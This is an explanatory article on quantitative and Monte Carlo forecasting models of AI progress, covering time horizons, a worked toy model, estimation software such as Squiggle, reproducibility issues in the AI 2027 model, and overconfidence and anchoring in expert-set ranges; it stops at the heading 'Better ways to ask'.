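# Quantitative and Monte Carlo models of AI futures and their pitfalls

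## How a Monte Carlo model of an AI future works

A Monte Carlo model is a calculation that a computer repeats thousands of times, each time drawing new random values for the uncertain quantities. The model's probability for an outcome is the share of runs that end in it. Researchers use these models to forecast how AI will develop and affect the world. They write them in general-purpose code, in Guesstimate, which works like a spreadsheet, or in Squiggle, a small programming language for estimates.

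The models estimate four kinds of quantity. Some estimate the date when AI systems will reach a stated capability, such as doing all of a company's programming. Others estimate how long progress will take from one milestone to another. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), built by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, estimates both. With the inputs preferred by Eli Lifland, one of its builders, it gives a 26% chance that AI will take less than a year to go from replacing a company's whole coding staff to being much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Models of catastrophe estimate a probability, often by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that would have to occur. If the first step has a 50% chance, and the second has a 20% chance if the first has happened, the chance of both is 10%. Models of a safety programme's value start from such a probability.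 If the programme would lower the 10% to 9.9%, the modeller multiplies the difference, one in a thousand, by the value of avoiding the catastrophe and compares the result with the programme's cost.

The Monte Carlo method dates from 1946, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, recovering from brain surgery at Los Alamos, wondered how often a hand of solitaire can be won. The odds were too hard to calculate, so he thought of laying out the cards a hundred times and counting the successes. John von Neumann worked out a version for an electronic computer in a letter of 1947, Nick Metropolis named it after the casino town, and in 1948 the ENIAC computer ran the first calculations, on the paths of neutrons (Summerscales 2023, *Hitting the Jackpot*). The management consultant David Hertz brought the method to business in 1964 by applying it to investment decisions. Engelhard and Anderson (1983),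 in *A Method of Assessing Risk in Forestry Investments*, used his procedure on a pine plantation whose single best estimate of return was 5.1%, and the return reached that level in only 43% of 10,000 runs. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide from the international body for legal metrology, gives a standard procedure for engineers who calibrate instruments. AI forecasters later used the method in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, which estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, and in the timelines model behind the 2025 scenario AI 2027.

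### The parts of a model

Thomas Kwa built a compact example at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and described it in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He uses it to forecast when AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development work.

Kwa's model has eight inputs, or parameters, which are numbers the modeller has to supply. The AI Futures Model has 33. One of Kwa's inputs is the share of AI research work that AI could already do in January 2026, which he puts between 25% and 50%. Others set how quickly growing capability turns into further automation, and how much harder each software improvement is to find than the last. He describes the values as "basically educated guesses". For each input he supplies a distribution, a rule for how likely each value is. His distributions are triangular, meaning that the likelihood rises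 in a straight line from the lowest value to a peak, then falls in a straight line to the highest value.

Formulas connect the inputs to the answer. Kwa assumes that people work only on the tasks AI cannot do. If AI handles a fraction f of the tasks, the labour available for each remaining task is multiplied by 1/(1 − f), which is 1.33 when f is 25%, 2 when it is 50%, and 100 when it is 99%. The extra labour produces better software, which raises f, and the equations calculate how this feedback loop develops over time.

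Each random draw picks one value for every input and produces one possible history. Kwa's charts show 40 of these histories. The output distribution is the collection of results from all the draws, and its median falls in 2032.

### Time horizon, a quantity that many models extrapolate

Forecast dates for AI milestones often rely on the time horizon, a measure that METR staff introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans. According to the paper, the 50% horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

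METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI system's 50% time horizon. METR pays experts to do a large set of tasks, most of them in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and records how long each task takes. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time the experts took. The 50% horizon is the expert time at which the curve gives the system a 50% chance of success.

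A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long a system can run unattended. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project, and the tasks are tidier than most jobs. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from internal data at OpenAI and Google that horizons on real research work are far shorter than the benchmark suggests and are growing more slowly. If he is right, a model could forecast the benchmark perfectly and still be years off about when AI can do that work.

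### A toy model

The smallest useful timelines model has one formula:

months to threshold = doubling time × log2(threshold horizon / current horizon)

The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many doublings it takes to get from 1 to that number, so log2(8) is 3. Suppose the current horizon is 3 hours, a milestone's threshold is 400 hours, and the horizon doubles every 5 months. The horizon must then grow by a factor of 400/3, or about 133, which takes log2(133) ≈ 7.06 doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 35 months.

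That answer rests on point estimates, which are single best guesses for uncertain quantities. A Monte Carlo version of the formula replaces two of them with 90% intervals, 2.5 to 10 months for the doubling time and 40 to 4,000 hours for the threshold. For each quantity, the modeller gives a 5% chance that the value is below the interval and a 5% chance that it is above. The current horizon stays at 3 hours.

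All these inputs are illustrative. Three hours keeps the arithmetic easy but is below the state of the art, since in May 2026 METR had to warn that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), using tasks that take people far longer.

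The ranges are plausible, though. One milestone in AI forecasting is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one. If a year of work is 2,000 hours, his two changes reduce the toy model's answer from 60 months to 38. By August, the same three forecasters had conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite horizon does. Given that uncertainty, a hundredfold range for the threshold looks reasonable and may be too narrow.

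Both ranges use a lognormal distribution, the usual choice for positive quantities that might be several times larger or smaller than the best guess. The logarithm of such a quantity follows a bell curve, so the quantity is as likely to be above the middle value by a given factor as below it by the same factor. The middle of the range from 2.5 to 10 months is therefore 5 months, which is twice 2.5 and half of 10, rather than the arithmetic midpoint of 6.25. The distribution cannot go below zero, and it has a long tail of high values.

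### From one draw to ten thousand

The procedure, adapted from the one in OIML's guide, has six steps:

1. Choose the number of runs, say 10,000.
2. Draw one value at random for each input from its distribution.
3. Put the values into the formula and record the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the runs are done.
5. Sort the results from lowest to highest.
6. Read off the average, the middle value and whatever range is of interest.

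In one run of the toy model, the computer picks a random number between 0 and 1 for the doubling time and gets 0.80. It looks up the value that exceeds 80% of the doubling-time distribution, which is 7.1 months. For the threshold it picks 0.30, and the matching value is 192 hours. Going from 3 hours to 192 hours takes six doublings, a factor of 64. At 7.1 months each, that is about 43 months. The next run might pair a short doubling time with a high threshold. The modeller chose to treat the two inputs as independent, so the draw for one gives no information about the draw for the other.

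### Reading the output

Suppose that five runs gave 10, 10, 20, 30 and 130 months. The mean, or average, is 200/5 = 40 months. The median, or middle value, is 20, and the mode, or most common value, is 10. The 130-month run pulls the mean above the other four results but does not affect the median.

The 5th percentile is the value that 5% of runs fall below, and the median is the 50th percentile. The 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, which in 10,000 sorted runs is from about the 500th result to about the 9,500th. The standard deviation, another measure of spread, is the square root of the average squared distance between each result and the mean.

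For the toy model and its two uncertain inputs the figures are as follows.

| Quantity | Mode | Median | Mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time (months) | 4.2 | 5 | 5.5 | 2.5 to 10 |
| Threshold (hours) | 56 | 400 | 1,066 | 40 to 4,000 |
| Months to threshold | 27 | 34 | 39 | 14 to 78 |

In the threshold row, the mean, median and mode differ widely because the lognormal is wide. Two modellers could describe the same distribution, one as "about 1,000 hours" and the other as "most likely 56".

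The single calculation with medians gave 35 months, while the full model has a mean of about 39 and a standard deviation of about 21. The mean is higher because a tail of slow doubling times raises the average doubling time to 5.46 months, above the median of 5. Since the inputs are independent, the average result is the product of their averages, 5.46 × 7.06. The spread matters more than the higher mean, because a quarter of the runs reach the threshold within two years and one in twenty takes longer than six and a half. The single estimate of 35 months doesn't show this range.

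### What more runs can and cannot fix

Two people who run the toy model with different random numbers will get slightly different means because of sampling noise. The typical error in the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. The error is about 2 months with 100 runs, 0.2 months with 10,000 and 0.02 months with a million. A model this small takes little computing time, so it can be run enough times that the noise hardly matters.

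Running more simulations does not correct errors in the assumptions. If the doubling time should range from 2 to 8 months but the model uses 2.5 to 10, a million runs will give a precise mean result of 39 months when it should be 31. According to OIML's guide, the output of the Monte Carlo method is "defined completely by the model" and the distributions of its inputs.

The formula can also be wrong. The toy model assumes that every doubling takes the same time on average, whatever the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, he found a nearly linear relation between difficulty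 and the logarithm of the time humans take. This partly supports the assumption for a model that starts at 3 hours, but a threshold of 400 hours is far beyond what METR could reliably measure in May 2026.

The AI Futures Project encountered an error of this sort in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and had guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this implied a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. The 1.7 figure is an estimate that depends on METR's guess, so the model's error may be smaller than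 it looks. Sampling noise doesn't explain the error, because even a thousand runs measure a 4% probability to within about one percentage point. The group looked for the fault in the model's parameter values and structure.

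## Software for building and sharing the models

People checking a model for faults need to read it and rerun it, and the choice of software affects how easy that is. Modellers can use a spreadsheet with an add-in, a visual tool such as Guesstimate or Analytica, the estimation language Squiggle, or a general-purpose language such as Python or R.

### What each tool can express

An add-in such as @Risk or Crystal Ball lets the user put a distribution in a spreadsheet cell that would normally hold one number, and then runs the simulation. In Lumina's Analytica, the user draws a diagram in which boxes stand for quantities and arrows show which depend on which. Guesstimate runs in a web browser and has both cells and arrows.

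Squiggle models are written as text. In Squiggle's *Introduction*, QURI, the small nonprofit that maintains both Squiggle and Guesstimate, recommends the language for estimates that rest on intuition rather than data analysis. Squiggle cannot do Bayesian inference, which means working backwards from observations to the input values that probably produced them. A modeller who wants to use Bayesian inference to estimate the doubling time from METR's measurements has to use another language, such as Python or R, and then type the resulting range into Squiggle.

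Models of AI futures often need correlated inputs, where a high value of one tends to come with a high value of another. Many also need quantities that change over time, and feedback, where the result of one step alters the next. The tools differ in how they support these features.

| Tool | Correlated inputs | Change over time | Feedback | Very long tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet with add-in | User enters a correlation for each pair | One column per period | Formulas refer to the previous period's column | User sets the number of runs |
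| Guesstimate | Only through a shared input | One cell per period | No loops | 5,000 draws |
| Analytica | User can set a correlation | Built-in time dimension | A quantity can depend on its own earlier value | User sets the number of runs |
| Squiggle | Through a shared input | A function of time | User writes out the steps, and large models run slowly | User sets the number of draws |
| Python or R | Any kind, with enough code | Any kind | A loop in the program | As many draws as time allows |

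Feedback is a good reason to write the larger AI models in general-purpose code. In Kwa's model, for example, the program has to update automation and labour together at each step.

Software can also lose a correlation that the modeller expected it to keep. *FOLK WISDOM*, a set of notes on a version of Squiggle in C, gives a simple test in which a is 1 to 10, b is 2 × a, and the software calculates b/a. If each run uses a single draw of a, the answer is always 2. If the software makes a new draw every time a appears, the answer has a 90% interval from about 0.4 to 10. The notes describe the code as ambiguous in the original Squiggle and in Rethink Priorities' *Squigglepy*, which brings many of Squiggle's features to Python. Squiggle now stores a distribution as a list of samples by default, so dividing b by a item by item gives 2. A modeller can run the test in an unfamiliar tool before building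 a model that uses an input twice.

Long tails are a problem for any tool that relies on sampling, because a simulation includes only the extreme values it happens to draw. Guesstimate's *Distributions* gives the number of samples as 5,000, so only five draws represent the highest thousandth of a result. For the toy model's threshold, the typical error in the mean of 1,066 hours is about 37 hours with 5,000 draws and about 83 hours with 1,000, the initial setting in *Squiggle Early Access*. The forecast in months is much less affected, because the formula takes the logarithm of the threshold. The calculations themselves can also be inaccurate. QURI's early *Known Bugs* list warned that much of Squiggle's mathematics was imprecise enough to cause significant errors.

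### The toy model in Squiggle

In Squiggle, the toy model takes six lines:

```
currentHorizon = 3
doublingTime = 2.5 to 10
threshold = 40 to 4000
doublings = log(threshold / currentHorizon, 2)
monthsToThreshold = doublingTime * doublings
quantile(monthsToThreshold, 0.95)
```

The first line sets the current horizon at 3 hours. The next two set 90% intervals for the uncertain inputs. According to Squiggle's *Dist* reference page, the word "to" creates a lognormal distribution with the two numbers as its 5th and 95th percentiles. Both numbers must be positive.

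The fourth line calculates the number of doublings for each sampled threshold, and the 2 at the end sets the base of the logarithm. In about two out of 10,000 draws, the threshold is below 3 hours, and the number of doublings is negative because AI has already passed it. The fifth line multiplies the doublings by the time each one takes. Nothing in the code connects the doubling time to the threshold, so Squiggle treats them as independent. The last line returns the 95th percentile, and replacing it with `mean(monthsToThreshold)` would return the mean.

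The same model is nearly as short in Python or R, but two differences can cause mistakes. First, statistical packages usually describe a lognormal by the mean and standard deviation of its logarithm, as in RDocumentation's *dist_lognormal*. For the doubling time, those values are 1.61 and 0.42. A user who typed 2.5 and 10 instead would get a median of 12 months and a 95th percentile of about 170 million months, which is hard to miss. Second, the plain `log` function in both languages uses base e (about 2.718) unless the user specifies another base. Using it by mistake, with the medians as inputs, would give 24 months instead of 35. This error is easier to overlook because 24 months is also a plausible forecast.

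### The state of Squiggle and of automatic model-writing

QURI stopped developing new software in June 2026, when its founder, Ozzie Gooen, announced that he was leaving for Google DeepMind. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, he wrote that Guesstimate and Squiggle Hub, the site where people store and share Squiggle models, would keep running. QURI has no full-time staff, but it will install security updates and review outside contributions when it can. It has enough money for basic maintenance for at least four years, so anyone who wants a Squiggle model to stay available after 2030 should keep a copy elsewhere.

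Squiggle Hub also hosts Squiggle AI, which uses a language model to turn a question in ordinary English into a Squiggle program. The tool runs the program and sends any errors back to the language model to fix, repeating this until the code works. The language model can then revise the estimates and document them. When QURI released the tool in January 2025, most requests took between 20 seconds and 3 minutes. Gooen reported in *Introducing Squiggle AI* that building a model now took him 10–30 minutes instead of 2–3 hours.

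Gooen had no comparable figure for quality, which QURI had not measured, partly because nobody knows the true cost-effectiveness of most projects. About 20 participants across three workshops strongly preferred the tool to writing code by hand, but their preference is evidence of convenience rather than accuracy. He warned that the estimates were often far too confident and often left out important considerations, and that separate runs often reached very different results.

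Agreement between runs is weak evidence too. A reader asked for a cost-benefit analysis of the EU rule that bottle caps must stay attached to plastic bottles. Gooen gave the tool some background research, and two runs agreed on a cost of about €5.1 billion and a benefit of 30 to 3,000 years of healthy life. He found the cost plausible as a first pass but thought the benefit range was wildly overconfident if it was meant to include sea life. Both runs used the same language model, so they could easily share an error.

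These observations come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is much weaker than current models, so the error rate may have fallen since. But checking the programs may now take more work. When QURI switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gooen noted that the programs could grow from roughly 200 lines to roughly 500.

### Models as interactive websites

Some groups publish a model as a website where visitors can change the inputs and see a new forecast. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, both have online "playgrounds", and the AI Futures Model has aifuturesmodel.com. Davidson's model and GATE start from an estimate of how much computation it would take to train an AI that can do all tasks, and visitors can change that estimate. At aifuturesmodel.com, they can replace the builders' guesses with their own and choose whether the time horizon grows exponentially,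 or faster or slower than that.

Changing a model's inputs can greatly change its forecast. When Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model, his settings gave a date of 2040 for human-level AI. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that with the newer data, the model's median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s. An interactive site lets a reader who disagrees with one number change it and see how much it matters, without writing code.

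Visitors can't change the equations, though, which limits the futures they can explore. The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model assumes that training data improves in proportion to algorithms, so it has no separate input for a data shortage. It also leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and manufacturing. Lifland considers both important and corrects for them by hand, so a visitor who enters all of his preferred inputs will not get his forecast. He moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible data shortages and unknown mistakes in the model. He also raised from 43% to 60% the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years, partly because of hardware and wider economic automation.

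### What it takes to reproduce a result

To reproduce a forecast exactly, another person needs the code, the data, the versions of the model and its software, the random seed and the start date.

The seed is the number from which a computer calculates its sequence of "random" draws. According to QURI's *Releases*, the same Squiggle model with the same seed gives an identical result. Without the same seed, sampling noise makes a second run differ slightly from the first. With enough draws the difference is too small to matter, but an exact match makes it much easier to check whether a code change has altered the result.

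*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* examines the forecasting program behind the AI 2027 scenario. The critic, a computational physicist who writes as titotal, read METR's measurements off a published chart, which adds small errors. In June 2025, before the critique came out, the AI 2027 website added a new version of the model that moved Lifland's estimates back by about two years. A citation of "the AI 2027 timelines model" without a date could therefore refer to either version. To avoid this ambiguity, titotal linked to an archived copy of the original description.

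In a footnote, titotal also worried that the program seemed to start the simulation from the current date on the computer's clock. If so, the same code and inputs would give a later forecast each day.

In the toy model, median inputs give 35 months, so a run that starts on 1 April 2025 puts the milestone in March 2028. If someone runs the same file on 1 October and the program reads the date from the clock, the milestone moves to September 2028. This six-month shift occurs only because the starting horizon is still set to 3 hours. If the horizon had kept doubling every 5 months, it would have reached 6.9 hours by October, leaving 29 months, and the milestone would still fall in March 2028.

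AI 2027's simpler timelines model could have the same problem, since every simulation began with a horizon of exactly 15 minutes. According to titotal, the program also slowed progress after 2029, so a later start would put more of each simulated history into the slower period. A delay of a few days hardly matters in a forecast that spans years, but people who compare runs made months apart may mistake the effect of the later start for a change in the evidence. The solution is to make the start date an explicit input and to change it only together with the measurement for that date.

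### What open code achieved for AI 2027

The AI 2027 team published its code, about 300 lines, which allowed an outsider, titotal, to compare the program with its description. The description included a curve that the team had fitted to scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, to predict when AI would match the best human. The curve gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027. But titotal found that no function in the code used the RE-Bench data. The program took the date from ranges that the forecasters had entered, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland replied that the curve had "informed" these ranges. That may be true, but a reader of the description could easily have concluded that the data determined the date.

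A widely shared graph of the forecast had a similar problem. The team had presented it as AI 2027's prediction, but titotal found no trace of it in the code, and Lifland confirmed that the model had not produced it. He then wrote a program to compare the graph with real simulations, agreed that it did not represent them, and promised several corrections to the written description. In turn, titotal had to withdraw a claim that the description omitted the forecasters' ranges, which appeared in one of its tables.

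Readers could not have found the RE-Bench mismatch from the description alone. But the correction came late. Almost a million people had visited the AI 2027 website within weeks of its launch, and the critique appeared only after the June update. Open code also helps only if someone has time to understand it. The updated program contained many new equations that the team had not yet explained, and titotal decided not to examine them in detail.

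## Setting ranges and distributions for uncertain inputs

AI 2027's program based its dates on ranges that the forecasters entered. Most models of AI futures depend on such ranges because the true values of their inputs are unknown, so modellers have to turn evidence and opinion into distributions.

The usual method is to ask an expert for the 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile of an input, such as the toy model's doubling time, and then choose a distribution that matches the answers. A lognormal fits answers of 2.5, 5 and 10 months exactly, but none fits 3, 5 and 12 months, because a lognormal with 5th and 95th percentiles of 3 and 12 has a median of 6. In that case, either the expert must revise an answer or the modeller must choose another type of distribution.

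The last step is to check what the distribution implies about something easier to judge. Kwa's METR model has an input for how slowly better software leads to more automation, and he sets it between 1.5 and 4.2. Because this input is an exponent, even that modest-looking range makes a large difference. To raise the automated share of AI research from 50% to 73%, software must become 4.5 times as efficient if the exponent is 1.5, and 67 times as efficient if it is 4.2. Many experts could say whether a factor of 67 is plausible, but few have an opinion about the exponent itself.

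### Choosing a shape

A uniform distribution gives every value between two limits the same probability. The triangular distribution that Kwa used also has two limits, while the normal distribution, or bell curve, has none. The lognormal has only a lower limit, at zero. The metalog is a flexible family of distributions whose formula gives the value at each percentile, so a modeller can fit it to unevenly spaced percentile estimates such as 3, 5 and 12.

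The table applies each shape to a doubling time of 2.5 to 10 months. Those two numbers are absolute limits for the uniform and triangular distributions, and the 5th and 95th percentiles for the others. The triangular distribution peaks at 4.2 months, as the lognormal does.

| Shape | Median (months) | 1st percentile | 99th percentile | Chance above 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6.25 | 2.6 | 9.9 | 0 |
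| Triangular | 5.3 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 0 |
| Normal | 6.25 | 0.9 | 11.6 | 5% |
| Lognormal | 5.0 | 1.9 | 13.3 | 5% |
| Metalog with a lower limit of zero | 5.0 | 1.7 | 14.7 | 5% |

The triangular and lognormal inputs have similar means, 5.6 and 5.5 months, but their tails differ. Reaching the median threshold takes 7.06 doublings. The slowest 1% of draws take more than 94 months with the lognormal and more than 66 with the triangular, while the fastest 1% reach the threshold within 13 months with the lognormal and within 20 with the triangular.

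Much of this gap comes from using the ends of a 90% interval as limits. A triangular distribution from 1.2 to 12.1 months would have roughly the right 5th and 95th percentiles, though it would still exclude the slowest 2% of the lognormal. The normal distribution produces a negative doubling time in about 31 of 10,000 draws, which means that the horizon is shrinking and puts the milestone in the past.

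The lognormal and the metalog both fit the expert's three percentiles, but their 99th percentiles differ by more than a month. Three percentiles therefore do not determine the tail, which can dominate an average when a model multiplies the input by something very large.

For proportions, modellers often use the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. A beta with parameters 15 and 25 has a 90% interval from about 25% to 50%. Kwa used the same range as limits for the share of AI research that AI could already do. This distribution describes the belief of someone who began with no opinion, tested AI on 38 randomly chosen research tasks, and found that it could do 14.

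### Mixtures and a probability for "never"

When experts disagree, a modeller can use a mixture, which picks one expert at random in each run and draws from that expert's distribution. If one expert thinks the doubling time is about 3 months and another thinks it is about 8, a single bell-shaped curve would centre on 5.5, which neither of them believes. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has used a mixture of three methods for estimating how much effective compute (training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) an Automated Coder needs. One method is based on time horizons, one on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. Each forecaster assigns weights to the methods.

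A mixture can also include the possibility that something never happens. In the toy model, every draw of the doubling time is finite, so AI always reaches the threshold. If the modeller thinks there is a 20% chance that progress stops for good before then, a fifth of the runs should return "never". The median then rises from 34 months to about 40, the 95th percentile becomes "never", and the mean is no longer finite.

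Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project similarly used infinity as an input. He thought the group's model allowed too many slow transitions from an Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, because it leaves out the automation of chip research and production. He therefore capped the length of the transition in each run at two years, five years, ten years or infinity, with equal probability, so a quarter of the runs have no cap.

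The group's forecasts now assume that AI progress is as fast as technically feasible. Anyone who wants to forecast the actual date has to add a probability that governments or companies slow or stop progress.

### A worked example: coding uplift

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the AI Futures Project extrapolates the part above 1. Its simple model has three inputs:

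months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log2((uplift at Automated Coder − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2x now, that it will be 20x at the Automated Coder milestone, and that (uplift − 1) doubles every 5 months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log2(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the milestone arrives around May 2028.

Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound on the current uplift from AI. The figure comes from an experiment that METR (2026) started in August 2025. METR paid 57 experienced open-source developers to work on more than 800 tasks of their own choosing, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The ten developers who had taken part in an earlier trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, a speed-up of about 1.2x. The new recruits took 4% less time, or 1.04x. Both estimates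 were uncertain enough to be consistent with no speed-up.

METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers, using deliberately high values, and still found a speed-up of only about 20%.

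The case for 2x therefore rests mostly on other evidence. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4x on average. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole, and the uplift for coding alone is presumably higher. A leading AI company in August 2026 also had better tools than METR's volunteers had in late 2025. But staff surveys can be badly misleading. In METR's first trial, developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had sped them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). Raising the current uplift from 2x to 4x would cut the forecast from 21 months to 13, and lowering it to 1.2x would lengthen the forecast to 33.

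Anthropic's surveys gave an uplift of 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4x for Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later. The part above 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, a factor of 12, which implies a doubling time of about 2 months. Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term capability trend, so the forecasters replaced its release date with the date when a model on the trend would have been as capable, and got a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months because he gave some weight to the longer estimates of Lifland and Greenblatt.

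The forecasters admit that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that a steady bias would not affect the growth rate. That is right if staff always exaggerate the part above 1 by the same factor. But the two surveys differed, since the 1.25x is a median among people selected for heavy use of Claude Code and the 4x is a geometric mean. The doubling time is also sensitive to the starting figure, because 1.25x is so close to 1. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* describes another Anthropic survey from late 2025, in which 132 engineers reported a 50% productivity boost. Starting from 1.5x instead of 1.25x, with the same correction for Mythos Preview, gives a doubling time of nearly 5 months.

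The estimate of uplift at the Automated Coder isn't based on measurement. The group's full model gives a median of 32x, which the forecasters lowered to 20x because the model leaves out the possibility that AI does coding tasks less efficiently than people. Using 32x would add only about four months.

The forecasters also write that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing inputs. They tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland had seen the simple model's output before he set his uplift inputs. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method without knowing the others' forecasts.

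### Why intervals are usually too narrow

People are much worse at judging how far off their estimates might be than at giving medians. The best-known experiment is in Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (2013), which had circulated as a draft since 1969. The subjects, mostly Harvard Business School students who knew the basics of decision analysis, gave percentiles for quantities whose true values they did not know. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, report that the truth should have fallen outside one group's 1st-to-99th-percentile ranges 2% of the time but did so 46% of the time. Another group's ranges should have missed the truth once in 500 questions but missed it 40% of the time.

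In Soll and Klayman's *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), people answered questions such as when the first hot-air balloon flew by giving a low and a high estimate for a stated level of confidence. Their intervals contained the answer much less often than they should have. In one comparison of 80% intervals, quoted in an essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern, only 39% contained the answer.

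Expertise doesn't reliably make people's ranges more likely to contain the true value. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked IT professionals and students about both the IT industry and the students' university. On their own subject, people gave intervals that were closer to the truth but also narrower, so the intervals contained the true value about as often as on the other subject.

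Historical data may not keep people from setting ranges too narrowly. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a study of 31 people who received long historical records for 14 quantities, such as quarterly consumer prices, and had to forecast the next values. The true values fell outside their 98% ranges 42% of the time. On 11 of the questions, a range from the lowest to the highest value in the record would have produced no misses. A forecaster using a chart of AI time horizons to set a range is in much the same position.

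Some weather forecasters set well-calibrated ranges. In two experiments on predicting the next day's high temperature, their ranges should have missed 25% of the time and actually missed 21% and 27% of the time. These forecasters learn the answer within a day, whereas people who forecast AI milestones may wait years.

If the toy model's interval of 2.5 to 10 months contains the truth only half the time, the matching lognormal has a 90% interval of 0.9 to 27 months. Applying this correction automatically would be a mistake, since quiz questions may be harder or easier than the forecast in question. But overconfidence is a concern in a model with many inputs, because if every range is too narrow, the errors compound instead of cancelling. Lichtenstein and colleagues raised this problem about a $3 million study of nuclear safety, which used lognormal failure rates with 5th and 95th percentiles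 at each level of the analysis.

### Anchoring and borrowed inputs

A number that someone has just considered can pull their estimate towards it, an effect called anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an exact estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found that the typical gap between estimates after high and low anchors was about 0.8 standard deviations. The effect stayed large after a correction for unpublished studies, but it was weak or absent when people saw a number without comparing it with anything.

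Anchoring might also explain narrow intervals, if people begin with a best guess and don't move far enough away from it. The evidence is mixed. In one experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, people who gave the middle percentiles first had fewer misses at the extremes than people who began with the extremes, the opposite of what anchoring would predict. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no evidence that people adjust in one direction from an anchor.

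AI modellers are exposed to anchors whenever they read one another's work. Kwa took his inputs partly "from other AI timelines models and asking around", and his path for computing power after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model. Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, a borrowed input may reflect real evidence, so using it can be sensible, but there is a risk of counting that evidence twice. Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. His simpler equations do give a similar answer, but that agreement can't reveal a mistaken guess that both models use.

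Borrowed ranges can also exclude plausible values. Kwa's limits for AI's share of research work restrict the uplift in January 2026 to between 1.33x and 2x. Two weeks after his note, METR published raw estimates of 1.04x and 1.2x. These were for open-source developers and are probably too low, but they are a reason to give values below 1.33x some probability.

### Better ways to ask

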